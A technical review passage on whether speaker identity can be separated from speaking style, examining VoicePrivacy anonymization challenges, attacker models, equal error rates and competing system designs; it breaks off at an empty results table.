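# Whether Identity Can Be Separated from Style in Generated Speech and Text

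## What it means to separate identity from style, and how separation is tested

Some speech generators can imitate how a person talks from a few seconds of recording, and a language model can imitate how a person writes from a few pages of prose. Some safety rules for these systems are style-without-identity rules, which let a model reproduce a person's manner (accent, rhythm, tone, turns of phrase) but not the voice or authorship by which other people would recognise that person.

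A woman might ask a story-reading app for a stock voice with her late grandfather's Glasgow accent and long pauses. The app separates his style from his identity if the voice has the accent and pauses, but a cousin who overhears the story doesn't mistake it for a recording of him. Similarly, a shop owner might ask a chatbot to rewrite a newsletter in the short sentences and dry asides of a newspaper columnist. The chatbot succeeds if subscribers notice the dryness but nobody believes the columnist wrote it.

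Both examples presuppose that style can be separated from identity. Whether it can depends on what counts as style, which researchers disagree about, and on who is trying to recognise the person and with what tools.

### Timbre, prosody, accent and written style

Timbre is the quality of a voice that still differs when two people sing the same note equally loudly. It comes largely from the vocal tract and the vocal folds, so speakers have limited control over it. Prosody is the pitch, timing and loudness of speech across an utterance. *InstructTTSEval* (2025), a benchmark for speech generators, defines an accent in its labelling instructions as a way of pronouncing words that indicates where speakers come from, their social background, or that they are not native speakers. "Style" in speech usually means the whole manner of delivery, including prosody and accent.

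Written style is a writer's habitual choice of words, syntax and punctuation, such as sentence length, whether a comma goes before "and", and which adverbs recur. Writing has no equivalent of timbre. A speech generator can at least try to keep the delivery and change the timbre, but in a text, everything that marks the author, other than the subject matter, is style. For text, the rule therefore has to divide style itself into features that count as identity and features that don't.

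Even within speech research, papers draw the line between identity and style in different places. *Vevo* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a speech generator with separate controls for voice and manner, divides speech into what someone says (content), how they say it (style) and who is speaking (timbre). Accent and emotion fall under style, and timbre alone represents the person. *SemAlignVC* (Mehta, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a voice converter, a program that turns a recording of one person into another person's voice. The paper counts accent, style and emotion as parts of speaker identity along with timbre, although its system converts only the timbre. The two papers share five authors. *StyleStream* (Liu, Lee and Anumanchipalli, 2026) instead groups timbre, accent and emotion under the term "voice style".

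| Source | Timbre | Accent | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | identity | style | style |
| Mehta and colleagues | identity | identity | identity |
| Liu and colleagues | style | style | style |

The definition of "style" changes what a rule such as "the model may copy style" permits. Under the definition in *StyleStream*, a developer who wrote that rule would allow a full copy of the voice, while under the definition in *SemAlignVC*, the rule would not allow the model to copy an accent.

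Some definitions also settle in advance whether identity can be separated from style. The listener instructions in *FC-TTS* (2026), a paper on another speech generator with separate controls, describe timbre as the overall vocal characteristics that allow listeners to identify the speaker, including pitch range. They describe speaking style as habitual patterns such as rate and rhythm, together with emotion. These definitions make it unclear how to classify a rhythm by which friends recognize someone on the phone, since it identifies the speaker but is listed under style.

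*Scaling Rich Style-Prompted Text-to-Speech Datasets* (2025) divides its style labels into intrinsic ones, which describe the speaker (pitch, texture, rhythm, accent), and situational ones, which vary with the occasion (emotion, expressiveness, speed). The researchers acknowledge that volume, speed and rhythm can be either. They classed rhythm as intrinsic because human annotators labelled it as a trait of the speaker, and speed as situational because they extracted it from single utterances.

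### When a feature identifies someone

Forensic phoneticians, who compare voices for courts, have working criteria for what identifies a speaker that do not depend on labels. *Revisiting the speaker discriminatory power of vowel formant frequencies*, a study of vowel resonances across speaking styles, says that a good identifying feature should, most importantly, vary a lot between speakers and little within one speaker. It should also remain reliable despite disguise, imitation and telephone transmission, occur often, and be easy to measure.

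As an invented example, suppose the people in an office have average speaking rates between 3.5 and 6.5 syllables a second, and each person stays within a quarter of a syllable per second of their own average from day to day. An observer could then distinguish about six bands within the range, so rate alone narrows the possible speakers to roughly a sixth of the office. If each person's rate instead varied by 1.5 syllables per second in either direction, one speaker could cover the whole range, and rate would not help identify the speaker. A second habit with six bands, independent of the first, would make 36 combinations, enough to single out many people in a small office even though neither habit does so alone.

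A passing mood mostly fails this test, because it changes one person's voice a good deal and changes other people's voices in similar ways. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, review decades of measurements along these lines. Emotion shifts pitch, intensity and timing. In a flight simulator, heavier mental load raised pilots' average pitch and loudness, and fatigue, illness and the choice of audience leave traces too. For anyone trying to recognise a speaker all this is noise. (How a particular person shows anger may itself be a habit, hence "mostly".)

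Accent falls between identity and style. It is information about a group, so *Acoustic analysis of vowel formant frequencies in genetically-related and non-genetically related speakers* distinguishes the social information in speech from the idiosyncratic. How much an accent helps identify a speaker depends on who the other candidates are. A Glasgow accent is nearly useless for identifying a speaker in Glasgow but may be enough in an office in Lisbon.

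The phonetician Francis Nolan distinguishes the "constraints" that a vocal tract imposes from the "choices" a speaker makes, and Yang and colleagues adopt this distinction. The rule does not divide features the same way, with constraints as identity and choices as style. A choice that someone makes the same way every day varies little within that person, and if others choose differently, it identifies that person as well as their body does. This is awkward for the rule because people who want a model to capture someone's manner want what is distinctive and habitual in it, and those properties make a feature identifying.

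The opposite mistake is to treat identity as a fixed object inside the voice that a good enough filter could remove. Yang and colleagues trace this idea to the "voiceprint" of the 1960s, when Lawrence Kersta matched spectrograms (pictures of the sound energy in speech) by eye and reported 99.65% correct identifications. His recordings were of isolated words, all made around the same time, and the right speaker was always among the candidates. In a later study at Michigan State University, 29 trained examiners made 34,996 comparisons. Under conditions closer to forensic work, they made false matches about 6% of the time and missed true matches about 13% of the time. Both speaker recognition and attempts to prevent it should therefore be described by error rates under stated conditions. Saying that identity has been removed can only mean that a particular observer, with particular material,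 now makes many more mistakes.

### Two failures: re-identification and impersonation

The rule has to prevent re-identification, which means linking a processed recording or text back to the person it came from. It also has to prevent impersonation, which means producing output that people take to be a particular person's.

Speech can be traceable to a person whom listeners would not recognise in it, and the reverse is also possible. If a company builds a speech generator from one call-centre agent's recordings and gives it a new voice, customers will not think of the agent, but someone with the right software and a few old recordings of the agent might still make the link. If a mimic imitates a politician in a radio advertisement, listeners may be fooled even though the advertisement uses no recording of the politician.

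Researchers test impersonation by asking people whether two clips have the same speaker. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, and played pairs of clips to 304 listeners without telling them that some might be AI-generated. When both clips were real recordings of one speaker, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone, the median listener answered "same" for 83.3% of pairs. For two different people whose voices software had identified as similar, the figure was 11.1%, so listeners were not simply answering "same" to everything.

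Those clones copied timbre and manner together, so the result does not show what manner does alone. The same design could easily test that by giving a stock voice the speaker's accent and rhythm and measuring how far the share of "same" answers rises above that 11%. The choice of listeners would matter. In experiments with naturally difficult voice material, *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers* found that familiarity made listeners better at recognising one person across varied recordings. Strangers' answers may therefore be a poor guide to what the cousin in the first example would hear.

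Researchers usually test re-identification with speaker verification software, which scores whether two recordings come from the same speaker. The counterpart for text is authorship attribution, which identifies a writer from features of the prose. Human and machine tests can give conflicting results in either direction. *Any-to-any Speaker Attribute Perturbation for Asynchronous Voice Anonymization* (2025) describes a method for altering recordings so that verification software cannot match them to the speaker but human listeners still hear the same voice. Its output could pass a re-identification test run by software but would fail any impersonation test.

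The reverse happened at the first VoicePrivacy Challenge, a benchmark competition for voice anonymization, which makes speech seem to come from another speaker while keeping the words. In *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues, 2021), 47 native English speakers rated how alike the original and processed voices sounded. By that measure, every system hid the speaker well. But if the person running verification software took one simple extra step, the software could match recordings processed by one of the systems, K2, almost as reliably as untouched ones.

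### Three attackers

That step is part of what the benchmark calls an attack model. The VoicePrivacy organisers treat privacy as a game between a user and an attacker. The user releases recordings in the voice of a pseudo-speaker, a substitute who may not be a real person. The attacker has other recordings of known people and tries to identify which of them is speaking. Software turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar voices lie close together, and scores how close two embeddings are. Tomashenko and colleagues distinguish three attackers by what they know and how they use that knowledge.

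- The ignorant attacker does not realise that the released recording has gone through an anonymizer. This attacker compares it with ordinary recordings of the suspects, using software trained on ordinary speech.
- The lazy-informed attacker has the same anonymizer and runs the suspects' recordings through it, so that both sides of each comparison carry the same processing. The software is still the ordinary kind.
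- The semi-informed attacker also anonymizes a large body of training speech and retrains the software on it, so that the software becomes sensitive to whatever traces of a speaker get through that particular anonymizer.

None of the three attackers knows which pseudo-speaker the user received. *Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers* (2019) included an attacker who does. Tomashenko and colleagues left that case out because they considered it of little practical interest. They noted that earlier work had shown such an attacker identifies speakers as accurately as from unprocessed speech, and that users can avoid the attack by using a new random pseudo-speaker for each conversation.

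The term "semi-informed attacker" now describes a stronger attacker than it did in 2024, when it meant software trained on anonymized speech. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, instead starts from a model already trained on about 9,000 hours of speech from voice converters, then adapts it to the anonymizer under test. Results against a semi-informed attacker from different years are therefore not directly comparable. The plan still collects scores for a lazy-informed attacker but leaves them out of the ranking. Even stronger attackers are possible. According to *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025), the standard attacker of 2024 did not use similarities in what people say or regularities in how a system picks its pseudo-speakers. Attackers can also use facts from outside the recording, and *The Impact of Side Information on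 Voice Privacy* (2026) tests whether an ignorant and a semi-informed attacker can isolate exactly one individual when given the speaker's neighbourhood and household size.

### The equal error rate

The usual score for all these attackers is the equal error rate (EER). Verification software gives each pair of recordings a similarity score and counts the pair as the same speaker if the score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold makes the attacker miss more pairs that share a speaker but wrongly accept fewer pairs that do not. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. For example, suppose a test has 100 pairs that share a speaker and 1,000 that do not. If the attacker misses 25 of the 100 and wrongly accepts 250 of the 1,000 at the same threshold, both rates are 25%, so the EER is 25%.

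Random guessing gives an EER of 50%, and lower values mean easier re-identification. An EER of 25% is far from anonymity, but most of the matches the attacker announces can still be wrong. In the example, the attacker accepts 325 pairs, of which only 75 are correct, fewer than one in four. This share depends on how many wrong candidates are in the pool. The English test set of the 2020 and 2024 challenges has 997 same-speaker and 20,653 different-speaker pairs, so at the same EER only about one accepted pair in eight would be correct. Stricter thresholds and several recordings of the same person would improve the attacker's odds, but the EER does not reflect either.

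An EER also depends as much on the attacker as on the anonymizer. System K2 is the clearest example. Its EER was above 50% against the ignorant attacker, the third-best result in the 2020 challenge, but 3.75% against the lazy-informed attacker, close to the 3.29% for unprotected speech. Tomashenko and colleagues explain that K2's output is acoustically very different from the originals, so software comparing the two finds no match. This mismatch had hidden the speakers, and it disappeared once the attacker processed both sides in the same way. Because K2 had drawn its pseudo-speakers from the small test set, its output then rarely led the attacker to confuse one speaker with another.

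K2 was an extreme case, but every system in that challenge lost protection when the attacker anonymized the comparison recordings. The highest remaining EER was 37.79%, and the systems that beat the organisers' main baseline against the ignorant attacker were not the ones that beat it against the lazy-informed one. The EER fell again for the six systems that the organisers also tested with retrained software. A low EER therefore shows that an attacker can still link recordings to the speaker, but a high EER shows only that one attacker failed. A developer can get a high EER by testing against a careless attacker.

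### Checking that something survives

Replacing a recording with static would give a perfect EER, so the benchmarks also measure how much of the speech is preserved. The word error rate (WER) is the number of words a speech recogniser substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. One wrong word and one missing word in a twenty-word sentence give a WER of 10%.

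Unweighted average recall (UAR) is a similar measure for emotion. A classifier labels each clip as neutral, sad, angry or happy, and UAR is the plain average of its accuracy on each of the four. Rare emotions therefore count as much as common ones, and a classifier that always answers "neutral" scores 100% on one class and 0% on the others, for an average of 25%, which is chance level. The ceiling is well below 100%, since the classifier in the 2026 plan reaches only about 71% on unprocessed recordings.

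Of these measures, only UAR assesses any aspect of style, and it covers just four emotions in English recordings by ten actors. The 2022 challenge also measured whether the pitch contour was preserved, but the 2024 edition dropped this check because it was not informative or reliable enough (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026). None of the three scores measures whether an anonymizer preserves an accent or a habit of pausing before the last word of a sentence. An anonymizer can therefore do well on all three while losing parts of a speaker's style that should be kept when only identity is removed.

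## VoicePrivacy 2024: removing the speaker while keeping words and emotion

In 2024 the VoicePrivacy organisers used these three scores to compare 36 anonymizers from 13 teams. They had in mind a call centre that sends recordings to an outside company for analysis. The company needs to know what callers say and something of how they feel, but not who they are. Emotion is only a small part of style, so the challenge tested a limited version of the style-without-identity rule. Most entries either kept much of the emotion or hid the speaker fairly well, but few did both.

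### The task and the recordings

*The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules. The only attacker is semi-informed and retrains speaker verification software on the anonymizer's output.

The 2024 edition changed how systems assign pseudo-speakers. In earlier editions, each speaker kept one substitute voice across all their recordings. Now a system must choose a pseudo-speaker for each utterance (a short stretch of speech) without using the other utterances or the speaker's identity. Three sentences from one caller may therefore come out in three different voices. A system may also use the same voice for every utterance by every speaker. In both cases, the voice no longer shows which sentences came from the same person. The attacker must anonymize the training speech by the same procedure, with fresh random choices for each utterance.

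VoicePrivacy 2024 used LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings, to measure privacy and how well the words were preserved. The attacker retrained on 364 hours of anonymized speech from 921 readers, then compared 1,496 anonymized test recordings by 40 other readers with known recordings of 29 of them. The challenge used IEMOCAP, twelve hours of scripted and improvised scenes between pairs of actors, to measure how well emotion was preserved. The emotion classifier was trained on the speech of eight of the ten actors and labeled the speech of the other two.

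VoicePrivacy 2024 measured privacy and emotion on different speech. Systems had to hide the identity of calm readers and, separately, keep actors' emotions recognisable, but they never had to hide an angry speaker while keeping the anger. In their results paper, Tomashenko and colleagues accept that this may bias comparisons between systems, and say that IEMOCAP, the emotional speech dataset, has too few speakers for a privacy test. They also dropped the listening tests of earlier editions from the official evaluation, so the 2024 scores measure how well software can re-identify speakers, not whether a friend would recognise the voice.

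The organisers set four privacy categories, with minimum EERs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and ranked the systems in each category by WER and by UAR.

### How a typical system works

Most entries extract several properties of the speech, replace one of them and put the speech back together. B1, the oldest and simplest of the organisers' six baselines, works this way. A speech recogniser turns each short slice of the recording into 256 numbers that represent the sound being spoken. A pitch tracker records the voice's pitch at each moment, and another model condenses the whole recording into a speaker embedding of 512 numbers. From a pool of other people's embeddings, B1 selects the 200 least like the user's, then averages a random 100 of those. A synthesiser builds new speech from the averaged embedding and the user's own sounds and pitch.

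B1 scored an EER of 6.1%, barely better than the 4.6% for unprocessed speech. Of the three things it extracts, it replaces only the speaker embedding. It keeps the user's pitch contour, and the recogniser's numbers also carry traces of the voice because nothing in B1 forces the recogniser to discard them. An attacker who retrains on B1's output can learn to ignore the false embedding and use the rest. The better designs differ mainly in how much of the original speech they keep besides the words.

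The scores below are Tomashenko and colleagues' official results on the test recordings. System numbers begin with B for baselines and T for team entries, and an asterisk marks an entry that broke the rules.

| System | What it takes from the original recording | EER (%) | WER (%) | UAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed speech | everything | 4.6 | 1.85 | 71.1 |
| B2 | everything, with the resonances shifted | 4.5 | 9.95 | 53.5 |
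| T8-2 | speech sounds slice by slice, with their timing | 6.9 | 3.05 | 56.7 |
| B3 | speech sounds, their timing, randomly scaled pitch and loudness | 27.3 | 4.35 | 37.6 |
| B4 | a sequence of codes for the content | 30.3 | 5.90 | 42.8 |
| B5 | rounded-off speech sounds and pitch | 34.3 | 4.37 | 38.2 |
| T9 | speech sounds and an emotion embedding | 34.5 | 2.37 | 61.0 |
| T10-2* | separate codes for words and pitch | 40.4 | 3.22 | 60.8 |
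| T8-5 | as T8-1 or T8-2, chosen at random | 41.3 | 3.20 | 47.1 |
| T8-1 | words only | 49.5 | 3.75 | 30.6 |

### From shifted resonances to re-spoken text

B2 uses no machine learning. It finds the resonances in each slice of speech and represents each one as an angle φ, where 1 radian corresponds to about 2.5 kHz. It then replaces φ with φ^α, where α is chosen at random between 0.5 and 0.9 and stays fixed for the whole utterance. If α is 0.8, a resonance near 500 Hz moves up to about 700 Hz and one near 3,800 Hz moves down to about 3,500 Hz, so the voice sounds like someone else's. Rhythm, intonation and much of the emotion survive. But the attacker trains on hundreds of voices distorted in the same way, and B2's EER of 4.5% means that it gave no protection.

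T8-2, the Johns Hopkins University system described in *HLTCOE JHU Submission to the Voice Privacy Challenge 2024* (Li Xinyuan, Cai and colleagues, 2024), rebuilds the user's recording from a stranger's speech. It cuts the recording and at least five minutes of speech from a randomly chosen stranger into slices, then replaces each of the user's slices with the average of the four most similar slices from the stranger. This method is called nearest-neighbour voice conversion. The output closely resembles the stranger, yet the attacker's EER is only 6.9%. The new slices keep the order and pace of the old ones, so every lengthened vowel stays lengthened. Changing the speed of each recording by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 raised the team's own EER estimate only from 7.95% to 8.08%, possibly because a uniform change of speed leaves the relative lengths of the sounds intact.

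B5 uses a bottleneck to limit what gets through. The recogniser turns each slice of speech into 256 numbers, and B5 replaces them with the nearest entry in a fixed, finite set. Two people's slightly different "ee" sounds can round to the same entry, which removes the difference between the speakers. A synthesiser then combines the rounded sounds with the original pitch and one of 247 stock voices. The recogniser also matters. B6, the same system with a simpler recogniser, reached an EER of only 21.1% and got more than twice as many words wrong.

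B3 and B4 reach similar privacy with different methods. B3 transcribes the user's speech sounds, keeps their durations, and multiplies the pitch and loudness of each sound by separate random factors between 0.6 and 1.4. It then synthesizes the speech in an artificial voice generated by a neural network, rejecting any voice too close to the user's. B4 converts the user's speech into codes for its content and gives them, with a sample of a pseudo-speaker's voice, to an audio language model that generates the speech in that voice.

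T8-1 has the narrowest bottleneck, ordinary text. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper transcribes the recording, and a speech generator reads the transcript in one of 904 voices picked at random. No pitch or timing gets through, and the EER of 49.5% is about what an attacker would get by guessing. The words are well preserved because Whisper makes few mistakes on audiobooks, but the emotion is lost. The UAR of 30.6% is close to the chance level of 25%, and the classifier recognised almost none of the sad recordings as sad.

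T10-2 is the most ambitious attempt to remove the speaker while keeping both words and emotion. *NPU-NTU System for Voice Privacy 2024 Challenge* (Yao, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2024) describes its neural codec, a network that compresses speech into codes and reconstructs it, trained here to separate the properties of speech one at a time. A speaker encoder produces a single vector for the whole recording, on the assumption that identity stays constant throughout. The system subtracts this vector from the compressed speech and passes the remainder through a series of quantizers, each of which encodes what the previous one missed. The first is trained to carry the words and the second to carry the pitch, which the team treats as a stand-in for emotion.

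To anonymize, T10-2 keeps the words and pitch and swaps the speaker vector for a blend:

s_anon = α · s_avg + (1 − α) · s_random

Here s_avg is the average of 20 other speakers' vectors, s_random is a vector of random numbers, and α sets the balance between them. T10-1 used α = 0.9 and T10-2 used 0.8. The extra randomness in T10-2 raised the EER from 36.9% to 40.4% and lowered the UAR from 64.5% to 60.8%.

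This design treats whatever stays constant through a recording as the speaker's identity and whatever varies as words or emotion. Pitch varies from moment to moment, so if a speaker habitually moves it in a certain way at the end of a sentence, the codec treats that habit as emotion and keeps it.

### The trade-off

Across all the entries, systems that kept more of the speaker's expression usually gave less privacy. The pattern is loose, because a poorly built system can do badly on both. T14-1, for example, had an EER of 5.1% and a UAR of only 44.2%. B5 and T9 have almost the same EER, but their UARs are 23 points apart. Systems from different teams differ in many ways at once, so cases where one team changed one thing are better evidence.

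The French telecoms company Orange submitted two systems that differ in how they handle pitch and timing. T38-1 discards the user's pitch and timing and predicts new ones from the content, while T38-2 copies both from the original recording. Copying them raised emotion recognition (UAR) from 32.2% to 37.0% and cut the word error rate (WER) from 8.2% to 3.9%. But it also lowered the equal error rate (EER) of speaker verification, where higher means more privacy, from 28.5% to 15.2%. Both systems used the same components for the content and the replacement voice, so the loss of privacy came from the copied pitch and timing.

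The Johns Hopkins group varied this more gradually in *Privacy versus Emotion Preservation Trade-offs in Emotion-Preserving Speaker Anonymization* (Cai, Li Xinyuan and colleagues, 2024). They began with a voice converter that changes timbre but not timing, which had an EER of 9.7% and a UAR of 49.6%. They then had a speech generator re-speak the transcript, copying voice and manner from the converted recording. The EER rose to 34.7% and the UAR fell to 43.0%. When the generator copied a random stranger's recording instead, the EER was 47.9% and the UAR 33.7%. Copying the converted recording rather than a stranger's therefore lowered the EER by 13 points, even though the user's voice had already been changed and only their manner was carried over.

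Cai and colleagues also tested how much a classifier trained only to recognise emotion learns about identity. They trained a very small speaker verification model on the embeddings that the challenge's emotion classifiers compute for unprocessed recordings. The model's average EER on the LibriSpeech test set was 9.9% for women and 5.9% for men. Ordinary verification software gets 8.8% and 0.4% on the same speech, so the emotion embeddings worked nearly as well as that software for women.

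The experiment shows that passing an emotion embedding from the user to the output may also pass on the user's identity, but not that a person's anger or sadness is itself identifying. An emotion embedding contains whatever information was useful for classification or wasn't removed in training, and training on only a handful of actors does little to make a classifier ignore timbre.

### The six systems above 40%

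Only six submitted systems reached the highest privacy category: T8-1, T30-2, T12-5, T25-1, T8-5 and T10-2. Two of them broke the rules. Tomashenko and colleagues name these as T10-2 and T12-5 in their discussion of the results, but mark T10-2 and T25-1 in their table of systems. The table is almost certainly right, because they explain what T25-1's team did wrong and mention no fault in their description of T12-5. They also call T8-5, with a UAR of 47%, the best rule-compliant system for emotion in this category, which would be false if T25-1, at 49%, had complied.

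T10's team broke the rule for training the attacker. The speech used to train the verification software must go through the anonymizer utterance by utterance, with the same randomisation as the test speech, and theirs did not. Training on mismatched speech weakens the attacker, which makes the EER too high. Yao and colleagues published scores for both settings. Their scores with the weaker attacker, 37.0% for T10-1 and 40.5% for T10-2, match the official ones. With the attacker that the 2024 rules require, T10-1 falls to 29.5% and T10-2 to 31.9%, and each drops a category. The organisers nevertheless describe T10-2 as the state of the art in balancing privacy against utility, based on the 40.5% figure.

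T25-1 predicts the emotion in the user's speech, picks a recording in which another person expresses the same emotion, and copies the voice and manner of that recording. The team, from the University of Science and Technology of China and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, first used an emotion classifier trained on IEMOCAP, the same collection that the organisers used for the emotion test. When they replaced it with a classifier trained on other data, the scores rose slightly, to an EER of 42.8% and a UAR of 50.1%. That version complies with the rules and beats T8-5 on both measures, though it makes more word errors.

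Cai and colleagues tried much the same idea, with weaker results. When they used the challenge's own emotion classifiers to choose the recording to copy, they reached an EER of 45.2% and a UAR of 52.4%. With an outside classifier, the UAR fell to 36.9%. They chose from audiobooks, while the other team chose from acted emotional speech, which may explain much of the gap between the two teams' results.

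Borrowed emotion partly escapes the trade-off, but it gives up part of what the style-without-identity rule is meant to allow. When the user is angry, the output expresses anger the way some actor does, not the way the user does. UAR doesn't measure this loss because it only checks which of four labels the classifier assigns. Such a system would be of little use to someone who wanted to hear a late relative's manner of speaking in another voice.

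T12-5 is B5 with a smoother pitch contour: it pulls the pitch at each moment toward the average of its neighbours. T12-6 also adds random noise to the pitch. The official EERs are 42.8% for T12-5 and 33.1% for T12-6, though it would be odd for extra noise to make a speaker easier to find. The team's own paper, *NTU-NPU System for Voice Privacy 2024 Challenge* (2024), reports the opposite order, with 37.5% for T12-5 and 43.2% for T12-6, although its emotion scores agree with the official ones to within a tenth of a point. Retraining the attacker can apparently move an EER by five or ten points, and the evaluation plan warns that a badly trained attacker gives a false sense of privacy. The lower figure is the safer one for each system because a successful attack counts no matter who runs it. By that standard, T12-5 falls short of 40% as well.

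Like T8-1, T30-2 transcribes the speech and generates new speech from the transcript, but it also feeds the original pitch into the speech generator to try to restore emotion. It had an EER of 46.3%, a UAR of 29.4% and more word errors than T8-1, so adding the pitch didn't help.

T8-5 sends each utterance at random to either the re-speaking system T8-1 or the voice converter T8-2. According to Li Xinyuan and colleagues, T8-1 gets 40% of the utterances. (The organisers' table implies the reverse, but the scores fit the team's account.) T8-5 had an EER of 41.3%, while the weighted average of the two systems' EERs would be about 24%. Its UAR of 47.1% is close to the weighted average of their UARs, so mixing the systems greatly improved privacy without sacrificing emotion preservation.

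The team borrowed the idea from research on data poisoning, in which a modest amount of bad training data does disproportionate damage to a model. Four in ten of the attacker's training recordings are labeled with a speaker's name but carry almost no trace of that speaker, and training on them makes the verification software less accurate. Li Xinyuan and colleagues warn that an informed attacker can undo much of this damage. Because the attacker has the anonymizer, one obvious approach is to train only on the voice converter's output and use the resulting model on every recording. On the 60% of utterances that went through the converter, that attacker would do nearly as well as against T8-2, whose EER is 6.9%. The average EER does not show this difference between utterances. Stronger attackers later lowered the scores of T8-5 and several other systems.

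### T9 and the systems that came after

T9, from Nanjing University of Posts and Telecommunications and a local company, is the strongest evidence against the view that the trade-off is unavoidable. It followed the rules and had an EER of 34.5%, a UAR of 61.0% and a word error rate of 2.37%, one of the lowest in the challenge. T9 has better privacy and fewer word errors than T10-2, whose corrected EER is 31.9%, and matches it on emotion. By contrast, Tomashenko and colleagues found that every system in the 2020 challenge made speech less natural and harder to understand.

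T9 resembles T8-2 but has a more complicated target voice. For each utterance, it takes 50 speech samples from each of four randomly chosen people and sorts slices of those samples into 2,000 clusters. It then blends the four slices nearest the centre of each cluster, using random weights. This produces a template voice that belongs to nobody and changes with every utterance. T9 also extracts an emotion embedding from the user's speech and feeds it to the synthesiser, and its training penalises output whose emotion differs from the original.

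The gap between T9 and T8-2, 34.5% against 6.9%, suggests that much of the leakage in ordinary voice conversion is avoidable. A system can make the standard attacker's job much harder without flattening all expression. Tomashenko and colleagues go further and write that the top designs "do not trade off emotion preservation for privacy gains". Their own scores for T10 contradict this, since increasing the randomness in that system lowered its UAR by almost four points. No published setting of T9 reaches the 40% category, so its scores don't show what it would lose by gaining the last few points of privacy.

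The 34.5% score is also open to doubt because T9 passes on an emotion embedding, the kind of information from which Cai and colleagues could recognise speakers, and because the score came from a standard attacker model with fixed settings. A later competition tested the leading systems against stronger attackers, but it took its entries from the 40% category and the baselines, so it did not test whether T9's score holds up.

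Later systems have mostly refined the separation of emotion from identity. *EASY* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) constrained emotion and speaker identity separately during training to stop each from leaking into the other, and it outperformed all the challenge's baselines. Live systems, which convert speech while the person is still talking, still preserve emotion less well. *StreamVoiceAnon+* (2026) trains such a system on pairs of recordings in which one speaker expresses two different emotions, so the model must take the emotion from the speech it is converting rather than from the sample of the target voice. Its UAR of 49.2% was the highest reported for a live system but about 12 points below T9's.

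## The same systems against stronger attackers, 2025 and 2026

All the official EERs from the 2024 challenge were measured with one standard attacker, whose design the teams could not change. In autumn 2024 the organisers released the output of seven anonymizers and asked teams to identify the speakers.

### Seven anonymizers and 55 attacks

*The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) defines a system's privacy as the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves. Attackers targeted the baselines B3, B4 and B5 and four entries with official EERs above 40% (T8-5, T10-2, T12-5 and T25-1). The organisers left out systems that simply transcribe speech and re-speak the text, so T8-1 and T30-2, which had the two highest EERs in 2024, were never tested against these attackers.

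For each target, contestants received the anonymized test recordings, known recordings of the suspects in original and anonymized form, 104,014 anonymized training recordings and a written description of the system. They could also run the code of the three baselines. They did not get the random numbers a system had drawn for each utterance, so they could not simply reverse its choices. The main change was that they could now use outside speech collections and pretrained models if they declared them in advance.

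Eleven of the 41 registered teams delivered results, making 55 submissions in total. According to *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, the best attacks lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25% to 44% of its original value. They also changed the ranking. T12-5 had been the most private of the seven systems, but its EER fell from 42.8% to 25.6%, level with B5, the baseline it modifies. T10-2's EER went from six points above B5's to three points below it.

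The organisers concluded that the 2024 scores had overestimated privacy, but that the best anonymizers still gave moderate protection, with EERs above 25%. Four of the seven systems met that threshold. The other three, B3, B4 and T10-2, ended between 19.6% and 22.5%, according to the winning scores that *DAST* (Arefeen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists beside those of its own attacker.

### Why the winners did better

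The 2024 attacker was trained on the anonymized speech of 921 readers, from which it had to learn both how voices differ and how the anonymizer disguises them. The team with the best attack on six of the seven systems started from a network that other researchers had trained to tell people apart in ordinary recordings of celebrities, so its attacker only had to learn the disguise. The team adapted the network to each anonymizer with LoRA, which freezes a model's existing weights and trains a small set of added ones.

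A different team had the best attack on T8-5. The team trained its network on a mixture of datasets and added a scoring module trained on anonymized speech. The module estimates how much embeddings vary between speakers and within one speaker, and uses both estimates to score each pair. The team's paper, *Attacking Voice Anonymization Systems with Augmented Feature and Speaker Identity Difference* (2024), reports that the attack lowered T8-5's EER by 14.7 points.

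The winning teams changed several things at once, so their scores do not show which change mattered most. Arefeen and colleagues changed only the input to the 2024 network. They replaced a plain measurement of the sound energy in each frequency band with the internal features of WavLM, a Microsoft model trained on about 94,000 hours of mostly unlabelled speech. They still trained the attacker from scratch on each anonymizer's output. The new input lowered the EER by 7 to 17 points, about as much as the winning attacks did.

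By contrast, first training that attacker on a million ordinary recordings with speaker labels made no consistent difference. With this extra training, the EER after retraining on the target's output fell from 19.7% to 19.2% for B3 but rose from 22.8% to 24.3% for B5. WavLM's features may already supply most of what an attacker can learn from ordinary speech.

Aloradi, Gaznepoglu and colleagues (2025) combined the sound of the recordings with their text in an attack that lowered T25-1's EER from 27.8% in the competition to 24.5%. Arefeen, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *SegReConcat*, cut anonymized speech into words and rearranged them to give an attacker more varied training material.

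### Training on voice converters

The biggest gains came from practice on disguised voices in general. Most anonymizers are voice converters with a different purpose, so an attacker can prepare for an anonymizer by training on converted speech from other systems. Arefeen and colleagues trained their attacker, DAST, in three stages:

1. The network learns to recognise 5,944 speakers in ordinary recordings.
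2. It learns to recognise 1,172 audiobook readers after eight voice converters have given them other people's voices. This stage uses about 2.6 million recordings, roughly 9,000 hours.
3. It trains briefly on the output of the anonymizer under attack.

None of the eight converters is among the seven anonymizers. In the second stage, each reader's speech keeps the same label when it is converted into many other voices, so the network can succeed only by using whatever stays the same across the conversions.

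The table gives EERs (%) from Arefeen and colleagues. "Stages 1 and 2" means the attacker had not trained on any output of the target system.

| System | 2024 attacker | Winning attack, Attacker Challenge | DAST, stages 1 and 2 | DAST, all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
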